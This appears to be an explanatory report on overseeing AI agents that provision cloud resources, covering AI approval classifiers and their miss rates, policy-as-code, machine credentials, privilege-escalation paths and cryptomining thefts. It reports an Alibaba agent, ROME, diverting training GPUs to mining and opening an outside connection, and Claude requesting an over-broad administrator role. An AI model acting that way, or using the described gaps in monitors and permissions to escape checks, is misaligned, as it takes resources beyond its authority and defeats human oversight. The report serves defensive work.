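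In the companies' own tests, miss rates range from under 1% for some planted attacks to 17% for Anthropic's real cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test on ambiguous operations tasks in which auto mode missed most of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization. A company should therefore test a model on the kinds of requests the company handles, including planted ones, as it would test a human reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the automated reviewer does not protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, because a harmful request can look harmless and the reviewer never checks what happens inside the sandbox.

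### Commands that hide their effects

A reviewer who reads only the command may not be able to tell what it will do. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell an agent to fetch some files before running its tests. The command looks routine, but the program it runs could send the user's data to an attacker.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that judges an agent's commands by their effects. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, runs the command there with the network disconnected, and records which files the command changes and what it tries to contact. An AI model compares this record with what the user asked for. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

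The team tested Caper on tasks in which an ordinary command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper and in at least 35% with each of six existing systems, including a rule checker and Claude Code's auto mode. Caper blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

Caper cannot undo effects outside its sandbox, such as renting a server. For cloud changes, the nearest equivalent to Caper is Terraform's plan, which human and AI reviewers both need to see.

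### Comparing rules, models and people

| | Written rule | AI model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every request that goes through the check | Every action that the company sends to it | As many as reviewers have time to read |
| Speed | Usually under a second | Usually seconds | Minutes to days |
| New situations | Applies the existing conditions, even where they make no sense | Can consider the user's purpose, but may misread it | Can ask questions and use knowledge from outside the request |
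| Audit | Anyone can run the same request again and get the same answer | Can give a reason, but may answer differently next time | Usually leaves a name and sometimes a reason |
| Accountability | Whoever approved the rule | Whoever chose the model and its instructions | The approver, if they had the time and power to refuse |

Written rules have their clearest advantage in an audit. Styra's *What is Open Policy Agent?* explains that OPA can send a log of its decisions to a central service. An investigator can reproduce any decision if the log includes the request and the version of the rule, and the company has kept any outside data the rule used, such as the count of running GPUs. A model's stated reason is easier to read than a rule written in Rego, but the investigator cannot prove that it caused the decision.

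Models are most useful where people would otherwise have to write hundreds of exceptions. Trębacz and colleagues describe using a model this way as giving up "determinism for expressivity". That trade makes sense for an agent's thousands of small actions inside a limited environment, but a spending limit should stay deterministic because a company gains little from making it flexible.

People remain responsible whichever form of approval a company uses, although it may become harder to tell who is responsible. If a rule allows a disastrous order, the employee who placed it can say that the system approved it, the engineer who wrote the rule can say that nobody mentioned split orders, and the manager who accepted the rule may have left. A company can prevent some of this by giving each rule a named owner and a review date, as the example rule requires for large GPU jobs.

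### Who writes and changes the rules

One argument for policy-as-code is that it keeps people in charge, because they make the decision once and software applies it. Reading 10,000 requests a day for two minutes each, as in the earlier example, takes 10,000 hours over a 30-day month. If the company changes its rules twice a month and spends eight hours reviewing each change, that takes 16 hours. People therefore have time to review each rule much more carefully than they could review each request.

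But the argument depends on people writing sensible rules and controlling any changes to them. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which is close to allowing everything. The users chose these rules themselves, but mostly to avoid making further decisions. When auto mode is on, Claude Code now ignores such broad rules.

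Rules are also often easier to change than the word "policy" suggests. When a company keeps its Terraform rules in a code repository, HashiCorp's software automatically uses each new version. Anyone who can get a change into that repository, which may include an AI agent, can change what the company permits. If the company requires two people to approve a large GPU order but only one to change the limit of 16, the second approval is easy to avoid.

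In Kubernetes, a user with enough permissions can delete the policies. Version 1.36 introduced an experimental fix that loads certain policies from files on the control plane's disk before the cluster accepts any requests (Kubernetes, 2026). No one can remove these policies through the ordinary API, and they can protect other policies from deletion. Whoever can edit the files still has full control, so the company needs to know who that is. It also has to keep the files identical on every control server, because Kubernetes does not do this.

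Sometimes the provider writes the rules instead of the customer. In a new version of its service, open to a limited number of customers, AWS manages the organization-wide limits, and customers cannot change the policy that applies to all users in a project. This may protect a small company from its own mistakes, but it leaves the decision to the provider's employees.

AI can also draft the rules. *ARPaCCino* (Romeo, Arena and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that turns a plain-language policy into Rego, checks infrastructure files against it and edits the files until they comply. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) translates written access policies into Rego, while *Reparo* (2026) generates and validates such policies. AWS's Greenlight turns customers' limits into formal rules. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and OPA, published a forecast that agents would turn requirements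 such as the payment-card standard into rules and deploy them, and that the agent enforcing the rules would also write the audit reports.

It is unclear how many companies already run rules drafted by AI. A good draft would save time, and a model may cover cases that an engineer would forget. But if an agent misreads the policy, it could write the wrong rule, change the servers to match and report that they comply, and every check would pass.

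Tests catch some of these errors. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) counts a draft as correct only if it compiles, meets style rules and passes positive and negative tests. Its pipeline uses Rego partly because people without technical training can read it and give feedback. But the 16-GPU rule would pass sensible tests of single orders and still allow the split order. Someone who did not draft the rule should write some of the tests, starting from what the company wants to prevent.

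Before a new rule takes effect, the company can also run last month's requests through the old and new versions and list every decision that would change. This list is much easier for the approver to judge than code. If raising the limit from 16 to 64 would have allowed 30 orders that the old rule refused, the approver can look at those 30. Agents should not have permission to change the rules that govern them, and at least one person who understands a rule's purpose should approve each change to it.

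### Which requests go where

A company can sort its requests by asking these questions in order:

1. Is there a condition under which the request is never acceptable? If so, a rule should refuse it. The company might bar GPU servers from accounts that have no use for them.
2. Is the request routine, and can software check everything that matters? If so, a rule should allow it, up to a limit on the total. Eight GPUs for a day belong here.
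3. Does the answer depend on what the user meant, and could the company cheaply undo a mistake? If so, a model should decide, and hand over to a person after repeated refusals. An agent tidying up test files is a good example.
4. Does the request fit none of these? Then a person should decide, with the full plan in front of them. This covers a scaling rule with a maximum of 200 GPU servers, a firewall change that could expose customer data, and any change to the rules themselves.

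The number of requests that need case-by-case sign-off has to stay small enough for reviewers to read each one carefully. If it grows, the company should look for common requests that a written rule could cover, instead of asking reviewers to work faster.

Whether a person should also check what a model has approved depends on how many of the model's missed mistakes the person would catch. In the earlier firewall example, the agent made a $500,000 mistake 2% of the time, and waiting for an engineer cost $1,000. If a model catches 83% of these mistakes first, the rest cost an average of $1,700 per request. An engineer who catches 80% of those saves $1,360, so the wait is still worthwhile. An engineer who catches only 5% saves $85, which is less than the wait costs. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught roughly 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed, although they caught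 13.6% of all the dangerous commands.

Several companies divide the work this way. OpenAI lets its own Codex agents contact expected internet addresses, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, ban the most dangerous commands and let the classifier judge others. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches back to checking each action by hand when working on Terraform, AWS or live systems. Vorwerck writes for Anthropic, which sells the product, but these customers' caution about production matches Anthropic's own advice.

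Meta does this sorting on a much larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that reviews proposed code changes. Rules first exclude sensitive code, including code covered by US financial reporting law. A statistical model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident, and an AI reviewer reads it. RADAR approves about 60% of the changes it reviews, and people review the rest. It had reviewed more than 535,000 changes by May 2026.

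Changes that went through RADAR caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes. Because Meta sends RADAR the changes that look safest, this suggests that Meta is good at identifying safe changes, but it doesn't show that RADAR reviews changes better than people do.

Meta also bases automatic approval on a task's record. A task that an AI agent performs repeatedly qualifies only after 60 days with no production incidents, few reversals and few rejections by people. Meta then limits how many of the task's changes can go through each day, up to 2,000 for the most trusted tasks. If a task causes an incident, Meta can permanently block it from automatic approval, which sends its changes back to human reviewers.

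## Issuing and limiting the credentials machines use

Rules and reviewers can stop a program from renting servers only if the program has no other way to get its request accepted. Suppose the company with eight GPUs wants a manager to approve every server, but its deployment program holds a key that the cloud accepts at any time. The program can launch servers whether or not the manager agrees, because the person who issued the key already gave it that power.

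This suggests that the decision about what can run has passed from the people who approve individual instances to the people who issue credentials. That is mostly true of who can start a server, less true of how many servers start, and even less true of what they do once they are running.

### Keys, roles and short-lived tokens

A machine identity is the account, key or certificate that a program uses to identify itself. The simplest kind is a long-lived key, a secret string that works until someone cancels it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, points out that such a key does not really prove identity, because the cloud will accept it from anyone who has a copy. People often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and thieves use them to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense.

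A role is a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. An administrator decides which programs may use the role, and the cloud gives them a token that expires, often within hours. A stolen token is therefore useful for less time than a stolen key. Many tokens still work for anyone who holds them, so NIST also points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a standard that ties a token to a second secret the program never sends. A copied token is much less useful without that secret.

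A program needs a credential to start a server, but the server keeps running after the credential expires. If a thief uses a one-hour token to start ten of the eight-GPU servers on a Friday night, together they cost about $415 an hour until someone stops them, or almost $20,000 over 48 hours. A server may also have a role of its own, which lets programs on it obtain new tokens.

### One program from start-up to its first request

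With workload identity, a program gets its identity from software that checks what the program is and where it is running, so it does not need a stored key. SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is a program that issues them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, explains that SPIRE automatically issues short-lived identities and keeps replacing them.

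Suppose the company wants a program to rent a GPU server every night and retrain its model:

1. Before the program first runs, an administrator registers it with SPIRE, listing properties that identify it, such as its name and the cluster it runs on. An administrator of the cloud account also sets the account to trust identities from the company's SPIRE server, and lets this program use a role that can start one kind of GPU server.
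2. The program starts without a key and asks SPIRE for an identity.
3. SPIRE compares the program with the registered properties. It gets its information from the operating system and the cluster, so the program cannot simply claim to be something else.
4. If the properties match, SPIRE gives the program a signed document that names it and expires after, say, an hour.
5. The program shows this document to the cloud, which checks the signature and returns a temporary token for the role. Engineers call this identity federation, because one system accepts identities that another has issued.
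6. The program uses the token to request a server. The cloud checks the token, the role's permissions and the account's quota, and starts the server if all three allow it.

Nobody approves steps 2 to 6. People made their decisions in step 1, and those decisions stay in force until someone changes them. To find out who let the program rent GPUs, an auditor should check who wrote the SPIRE registration, who set up the trust between the two systems, and who gave the role its permissions.

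This works well inside one organization, but SPIRE can verify only programs on infrastructure that its owner controls, and other companies have little reason to trust its checks. South also notes that confirming a program's identity is not enough when the program is an AI agent, because the same agent may behave differently each time it runs.

### Whose authority an agent uses

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's account. NIST says people commonly hand their own credentials to agents. The agent can then do anything that person can, and its actions appear in the logs as that person's. If an engineer's agent starts 20 servers overnight, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the engineer asked for them.

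Giving the agent its own identity solves part of this problem, because the company can give it fewer permissions than the engineer has and the log names the agent. But the log may not show who assigned the task. South therefore recommends tokens that name both the person who delegated the task and the agent carrying it out. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes checking every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority it has received. An engineer who can delete databases could then ask an agent to rent one server without letting it delete anything.

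An agent may also pass work to other agents, which need some permissions of their own. Each agent should pass on only the permissions the next one needs, but South found no clear mechanism for narrowing them along such a chain. A proposed standard called Transaction Tokens is meant to help by carrying the context of the original request from one program to the next.

Chains of delegation also make access harder to withdraw. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that records who delegated authority to whom and can cancel one link at a time. An agent shared by several people keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authority remains valid. One person's departure therefore doesn't disable the agent for everyone, but an administrator who cancels a single link could wrongly assume that the agent has lost its access.

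An "agent" named in a log could be a piece of software or one running copy of it. Engineers discussed this distinction at a recent internet standards meeting, Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* If a hundred copies share an identity, the log cannot show which one started a server. Flanagan also warns that more precise identifiers could let different services link a person's activities, so a service should not automatically receive everything the company's own investigators would want to know.

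### How a small permission becomes a large one

A list of an identity's permissions can greatly understate what it can do, because some permissions let it obtain others. Suppose the company has an agent that writes monthly reports and keeps them in the same repository as its deployment files:

```
report agent        --can edit-->    deployment files
deployment files    --control-->     deployment program
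deployment program  --can assign-->  administrator role
administrator role  --can start-->   any server
```

Nobody gave the report agent permission to start a server. But it can edit a file so that the deployment program assigns it the administrator role, and then start any server it likes. If *P*(*x*) is the set of actions that *x* can take directly, and *R*(*x*) contains *x* and everything it can reach by following the arrows, then what *x* can really do is

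the union of *P*(*y*) for every *y* in *R*(*x*).

For the report agent, that union includes everything an administrator can do. The company could break the chain by keeping the reports in a separate repository, or by requiring a person to approve each change to the deployment files. Stopping the deployment program from assigning the administrator role would be safer still, because it would also protect the company if someone took over the program itself.

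Anyone who can assign roles can therefore provision almost anything. Organization-wide rules can still restrict even an account's administrators, and the account has a quota. But an administrator can request a larger quota, and at the big providers software often approves the request.

Letting an agent create identities is less dangerous if new identities can never have more permissions than their creator, but the agent can still use them to get around other controls. If the company limits each identity to $1,000 of spending a day, an agent that creates 20 more can spend $21,000 a day. The new identities may also keep working after the company has revoked the first one.

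Microsoft's operations agent for Azure can run commands that assign roles if an administrator has given it enough permission. NHI Management Group's *How should organisations govern AI agents that can provision cloud resources?* recommends stricter controls for agents that can create secrets or change which identities a system trusts. The group has a commercial interest because it sells courses on machine identity, but the permission graph supports its advice.

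### The request for billing access

A billing incident that Anthropic reported from its own use of Claude Code shows how an agent might grant dangerous access by mistake. The task called for read-only access, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control at the root of the cloud account, and auto mode's classifier blocked the attempt.

If the grant had gone through, an identity meant for reading bills could have started servers and created more identities. The mistake could have gone unnoticed until someone misused the identity, and the log would have shown an ordinary grant of access.

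Anthropic does not say whether Claude's own permissions would have allowed it to complete the administrator grant. If they would have, someone had already made a mistake by letting an agent assign the most powerful role in the account. A company can prevent this by limiting the agent to a fixed list of roles that excludes administrator. The list would have blocked the grant every time, whereas the classifier had to detect the mismatch, and it misses some mismatches. The classifier is still useful for catching bad choices within the list, such as giving billing access to the wrong person.

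### How many machine identities there are

Independent figures on how many machine identities companies have are hard to find. VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), an article paid for by Cisco, which sells identity products, says many companies are planning for a non-human population "several times larger" than their human one. The article describes plans and does not count identities. Matt Caulfield, who works on Cisco's identity products, plausibly explains the growth by saying that companies hire people "over weeks or months" and agents "in minutes."

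Anthropic has better data on a related problem, how much freedom people give their agents. Many Claude Code users have rules that allow nearly any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. These figures do not show what the agents could reach in the cloud. But an agent running under a developer's local account can usually use any cloud credentials the developer has left there, so a company cannot assume that permission prompts will limit what the agent does with them.

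A company can learn more from its own records than from an industry average. It should count its active machine identities, those that have made no request in the past 90 days, and the permissions that the others have never used. A thief can still use an identity that the company no longer uses. Some unused permissions are worth keeping for emergencies, such as restoring a backup, so someone who knows the program should check the list before anything is deleted.

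The number of identities matters less than what each one can access. A company is at less risk with 500 identities that can each read one file than with five administrators' keys in a shared document.

### Standards for agent identity in 2026

In 2026, standards bodies and governments worked on how to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a NIST project to demonstrate this with commercially available products. Besides SPIFFE, they considered OAuth, which issues tokens that grant limited access, and SCIM, which creates, updates and removes accounts across systems. They also listed a standard that represents permissions as a graph, like the example above.

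They were still asking how to issue and revoke agents' keys, and how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The project would start with agents inside companies and leave out agents from untrusted sources, so at first it would not help a cloud provider identify a stranger's agent.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's (2026) description of a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The demonstration was still being planned then. In a March reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) said people and agents expect more detailed control than current identity systems provide.

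Work on the tokens themselves is further along. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting them from misuse. The guidelines advise US agencies and cloud providers on issuing, checking and revoking tokens, according to Jadhav (2026) in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. Governments have yet to apply such ideas to their own agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that an official, Doug Cossa, said in August that the US government had no unified system across agencies for identifying AI agents.

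The most specific advice is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends giving every agent its own identity and keeping a register of approved agents. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is not on the register, and agents should not be able to change their own privileges. The agencies also say companies should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice could hardly let an agent repair its production systems, so many customers of the operations agents now on sale must already be ignoring it.

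### What the issuer does not control

Even with a valid credential, a machine cannot provision a GPU server if the account's GPU quota is zero or the provider has none available. Credential issuers therefore share control over the number of servers with whoever sets the quota and pays the bill.

Credentials give operators even less control over what an agent does with its permissions. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a service can confirm that an agent's token is valid and covers the action, yet an attacker may have tricked the agent into using it on the wrong target. Agencies from five governments give the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then has the agent change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted identity took every action. Similarly, a role that lets a program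 start a GPU server usually doesn't restrict which AI model the server will run.

Approval of individual actions can still matter if the credential depends on it. For example, AWS's operations agent gets temporary credentials for a repair only after an operator approves it, so the agent lacks the credentials to make the repair if the operator refuses. An auditor can test any approval step by checking whether the program already holds a credential that would let it act without approval.

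### If software issues the credentials too

Issuing credentials can be as automated as launching servers. If a company had 600 programs and each got a new token every hour, its software would issue 14,400 tokens a day without anyone looking at them. Some systems don't need an administrator to register the program first. South describes a method of connecting agents to tools in which any program can register itself and receive credentials, with no link to a person or company that could answer for it.

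But the software follows rules, and relatively few people need the power to change them. In the earlier example, those people control SPIRE's signing key, its list of registered programs and the cloud's management account. An auditor who cannot examine 14,400 tokens a day can still interview all of these people and check every change they made in the past year.

The list must also include anyone who can recover those accounts. If password resets for the management account go to a shared mailbox, anyone who can read that mailbox may be able to take over the cloud account, depending on what other proof the provider requires. The provider's support staff may also be able to restore access. A company that has never reviewed the recovery process does not know who can take control of the account, even if it guards its administrators' logins.

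A company can keep root authority in a few hands only by limiting who and what can reach it. In the permission graph, the report agent was as powerful as an administrator but would not have appeared on any list of administrators. The auditor therefore has to follow the arrows backward from the most powerful roles and list every person and program that can reach them. If the list has hundreds of names, the reply to the objection fails for that company until it removes some of the arrows.

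### A checklist for machine identities

- **One owner.** Each identity should have one named person who can explain what it is for and has the authority to shut it down. When that person leaves, the company should transfer the identity or delete it. Two programs should not share an identity.
- **An expiry date.** Tokens should expire in hours or less, and the permission to obtain new ones should end with the task. If only the token expires, the program can keep renewing its access indefinitely.
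- **A spending limit.** Ordinary permissions control what a program can do and usually not how much it can spend. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that sets aside part of a budget before it issues a credential that works only once. With a limit of $2,000, two orders for the $997 server would succeed and a third would fail, even if all three arrived together. Until such a system is available, the company can put the program in its own cloud account with a small quota and turn off automatic quota increases.
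- **No right to create identities or assign roles.** The company should check indirect routes too, including files that a more powerful program obeys. If an agent's job is to set up access, it should be able to assign only roles on a short list, and people should control the list.
- **Tested revocation.** South advises deleting a compromised agent's identity from every connected system, because canceling its current credentials may leave it able to get new ones. The company should practice this on a harmless agent that has a server running and has passed some of its work to another agent. It should measure how long each system keeps accepting the agent's requests after the deletion, and then check whether the second agent still has access and whether the server is still running.

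## Detecting stolen computing power: the record of cryptomining

Thieves have been running programs on other people's cloud accounts for years, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. A mining program performs repetitive calculations that help maintain a digital currency and earns new coins in return. Mining suits thieves because it turns computing power into money without a product or customers. These thefts are also the longest record of people obtaining computing power without permission. Quotas have limited how much thieves could take, and monitoring has caught many of them. Human approval has mostly played no part, and in one large fraud the providers approved the thief's requests. But monitoring works partly because mining is easy to recognize, and a stolen AI model would be harder to spot.

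### From a leaked key to a running miner

A typical theft starts with a leaked key or a server that has a known security flaw. The thief's script starts as many servers as the account allows, or takes over those already running, and mines at the account owner's expense until somebody notices.

Attackers can start mining almost as soon as they take over a cloud server. In November 2021 Google published figures on 50 recently compromised cloud instances. According to SC Magazine, 86% of them were used to mine cryptocurrency, and in 58% of cases the attackers had downloaded the mining software within 22 seconds. Google concluded that the attacks were scripted and that it was nearly impossible for a person to intervene. ITPro's *Compromised Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers* adds that the attackers seemed to have scanned Google's network addresses for weak servers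 rather than targeting particular customers. The fastest takeover came less than 30 minutes after the server started.

The 86% figure comes from a small sample and is five years old. More recent figures are based on different cases. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) covers investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, in the second half of 2025. It finds that intruders targeted data in 73% of cloud incidents. That doesn't show that mining has become rare, because a company is more likely to hire investigators over stolen customer records than over an unexpected bill.

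In the same six months, thieves installed miners within about 48 hours after a flaw in some popular web software was announced. Flaws in customers' own software became the most common way into Google Cloud customers' systems, at 44.5%, overtaking weak or missing passwords and keys, at 27.2%. A company that protects all its keys can therefore still lose computing power. But a thief who gets in through a software flaw initially controls only an existing server, and can start more only if that server's role allows it or the thief finds another credential.

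(A different "22 seconds" also appears in reports about 2025. Cybersecurity Dive uses it for the time that criminals who break into a system take to hand their access to another group, down from about eight hours in 2022.)

### Recent campaigns at AWS and Microsoft customers

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on November 2, 2025. The intruder used valid credentials with near-administrator privileges and had miners running within 10 minutes of first gaining access.

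The intruder began by looking up the account's quotas, then set up 14 groups of servers. Each group was to start with 20 servers and could grow to 999, for a total of 280 at first and almost 14,000 at most. When the groups had used up their quota, the intruder started individual servers to use whatever remained. The quota therefore limited how much computing power the intruder could steal, and a customer that had turned on automatic quota increases might have let the intruder run more servers.

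Nobody in the victims' companies had to approve these launches, because the intruder sent the requests straight to AWS. AWS noticed the campaign when its engineers saw the same techniques in several customers' accounts, a pattern that no single customer could have seen. A packaged copy of the mining software had more than 100,000 downloads before its hosting site removed it. One victim's servers can download the software many times, so this figure is not a count of victims.

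AI systems have become targets too. On August 26, 2026, Microsoft (2026) described break-ins at three systems that companies use to run AI: a gateway that passes requests to AI models, a document-search system and a tool that automates workflows. The intruders installed mining software on two and sought keys for AI models on two. On the gateway, they also looked for other intruders' mining software and removed its scheduled jobs.

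### What a stolen dollar costs the victim

Mining cryptocurrency on stolen servers costs the victims far more than it earns the thieves. The *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) from Sysdig, a security company, traced about $8,100 in cryptocurrency to a group called TeamTNT and estimated that its victims had paid more than $430,000 for the computing, or about $53 for every dollar mined. This ratio covers only one group and only the coins that Sysdig could trace to it. Lang (2022), in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, calls the group's full impact unknowable.

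A thief will spend $53 on computing power to earn a dollar because somebody else is paying, so the price does nothing to discourage this kind of use. The same would apply to someone running a stolen AI model on a stolen account. In the summer of 2026, 32 H100s would have cost $4,000 a day, which might deter a thief who had to pay it but not one who had a large company's key.

### Stealing access to AI models

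Cloud companies host AI models for their customers, so a thief with the right credentials can send requests to those models at the account owner's expense, without starting any servers. Security companies call this LLMjacking.

Sysdig investigated a November 2025 break-in in which an intruder stole access to both AI models and GPUs. The intruder found an AWS customer's credentials in publicly readable storage and gained much broader permissions in less than 10 minutes. Several signs suggested that the intruder had used language models to explore the account and write code. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Is Turning Cloud Break-Ins Into a Race Against the Clock*, the intruder checked that the account kept no log of requests to AI models, then used several, including Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek and Llama. The intruder also set up a way to obtain fresh credentials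 for the models later.

The intruder had more trouble getting GPUs. SecurityBuzz's *Eight Minutes to Admin* reports five failed attempts to start a P5, an AWS server type with H100-class chips. Either a quota or a shortage of servers could explain the failures. The intruder then started a less powerful GPU server, which cost more than $32 an hour, and set it up for training models.

Someone who steals access to a model can use it but does not get a copy of the weights, so the provider can cut them off. Until then, they have an advanced model without having to find any accelerators, and a company that watches only its GPU quota will miss the theft. A log of model requests would show the theft, so a company should keep one and treat any attempt to turn off the log as an alarm. Microsoft also recommends giving each team its own key with a spending limit, instead of sharing one master key.

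### Charles Parks and the 10,000 students

Charles Parks obtained more than $3.5 million of computing without breaking into anyone's account. According to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, Parks opened numerous accounts with two cloud providers between January and August 2021, using various names and companies. He falsely told one provider that he was building an online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once. He used the computing to mine cryptocurrency worth nearly $1 million. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

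The providers approved higher levels of service for Parks. The earlier announcement of the charges, *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), says they also let him defer payment. They noticed something was wrong and asked about his usage and growing unpaid balances, but he deflected their questions.

Prosecutors don't say which of these decisions people made and which software made. But a story about students is something one tells a person, so staff probably approved at least some requests they should have refused. They may have had no reason to doubt the story at first, but they could later have compared it with what the servers were doing. A school with 10,000 students online exchanges a lot of data with them, while a miner keeps its processors busy and exchanges very little data.

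Deferred billing also weakened the practice of cutting off customers who don't pay, a check that doesn't require anyone to judge whether the students were real. If Parks used computing at a steady rate, he ran up about $440,000 a month, so cutting him off after two months would have prevented roughly three quarters of the loss.

The providers lost about $3.50 for each dollar Parks mined, far less than TeamTNT's victims did. The ratio depends on the hardware, the currency and its price. Parks mined in 2021, when prices were high, and one of his currencies was Ether, which was then profitable to mine on GPUs.

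### ROME, an agent that mined during training

In a case from Alibaba, the program suspected of stealing computing power already had access to the hardware. *Let It Flow* (2025), by an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes how the team built an AI agent called ROME. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks with real tools, software scores the results, and training makes successful behavior more likely. ROME was supposed to work inside a sandbox with restricted network access.

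Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptomining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then matched the alert times to episodes in which the agent was running code, and found in the logs that the agent had started the actions itself.

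According to *Let It Flow*, the agent had diverted GPUs from training to mining. It had also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address, which could have let someone outside control the server. Neither action was part of a task it had been given. The account does not specify how many GPUs the agent diverted or for how long.

It is much less clear why the agent did this. The team calls the behavior "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning but does not say what goal it served. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects it to a long-standing theory that advanced AI systems will seek resources such as money and computing power whatever their goals are. That connection goes beyond the published evidence, which includes no statement or plan from the agent explaining what the coins were for.

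Readers have suggested less dramatic explanations. In *sfv's Shortform*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter proposes that the agent installed a malicious software package. The outside connection would be very useful to an attacker but of little use to an agent already inside Alibaba Cloud. In another discussion, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a commenter points out that the incident appears in the part of the paper about preparing training data, so another model may have been responsible.

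That second discussion also quotes a follow-up statement attributed to Alibaba. According to the statement, a model assigned to investigate high processor use on a server simulated a miner to create something suspicious to find, and everything happened inside an isolated sandbox with no outside effects. That would be much less worrying than what *Let It Flow* reports, but it fits badly with the paper's account of diverted GPUs, behavior outside the intended sandbox and violations over several runs. Unless the team publishes its logs, it is reasonable to believe that mining-like activity came from an agent's session and to leave the motive open.

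No approval step or quota blocked the agent, because the team had already assigned the GPUs to training. Because the firewall ran separately from the training software and recognized the traffic, it caught the agent. The first alert did not end the problem, since the team was looking for a human intruder or a wrong setting. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team later tightened the model's restrictions and changed its training.

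### What gives a thief away, and how soon

Monitoring can detect the break-in or the mining itself. In the November 2025 campaign, AWS's monitoring detected that someone was using the credentials from an unfamiliar place and making requests unusual for the account. It also checks for connections to known mining addresses and for mining programs on the servers. AWS calls these methods highly effective, but it sells the monitoring service and doesn't say how many thefts it missed.

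Alibaba Cloud tells customers who suspect a miner to look for unknown programs that use a lot of processing power for a long time, and for suspicious network connections. Neither sign proves mining on its own. *Crypto miner process observed*, from the monitoring company Datadog, describes an alert that looked only for programs started with typical mining settings. Datadog replaced the alert in April 2026 with one that combines several signals.

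| Signal | When it can first appear | Would it also reveal a stolen AI model? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a key from an unfamiliar place or in an unusual way | Before the first server starts | Yes, if the thief is using a stolen key |
| An account suddenly starts many servers | Within minutes | Yes, if the account doesn't normally do so |
| A server contacts a known mining address | When mining starts | No |
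| Processors run at full capacity for hours | The same day | Rarely, because ordinary AI work looks similar |
| Charges rise or bills go unpaid | Hours to weeks later | Yes, unless the thief pays |

An alert can appear long before anyone acts on it, and many intrusions set off no alert that anyone reads. The median time before an organization learned of an intrusion was 14 days in 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Spies and North Korean workers with false identities, who try to stay hidden for months, pushed that figure up. Mandiant found that organizations were the first to detect the intrusion in only 52% of its 2025 investigations. Victims probably notice mining sooner than spying, since mining slows their programs and raises their bills, but a reliable median for mining alone is hard to find.

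The loss depends largely on how long the company takes to respond. Suppose a thief uses a stolen key to start an eight-GPU server on the company's account at $41.528 an hour. If an alert leads to a shutdown within an hour, the company loses about $42. If it acts on billing data that is 12 hours old, it loses about $500. If nobody notices for 14 days, it loses almost $14,000, or ten times as much if the quota allows the thief to run ten servers. Since a script can start mining in seconds, the company should let software suspend a suspicious key or block new launches immediately and have a person review the decision afterwards. A mistaken suspension is usually easy to reverse, although it could interrupt programs that depend on the key.

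### Would the same signals reveal a running model?

Cryptomining is only a partial guide to detecting AI reproduction, which means starting another running copy of a model. A break-in to run a stolen model would show the same signs as one to mine cryptocurrency. The thief would use a key from an unfamiliar place and suddenly request GPUs on an account normally used to run a website. But once the model was running, it would look much like honest customers' work on the same hardware.

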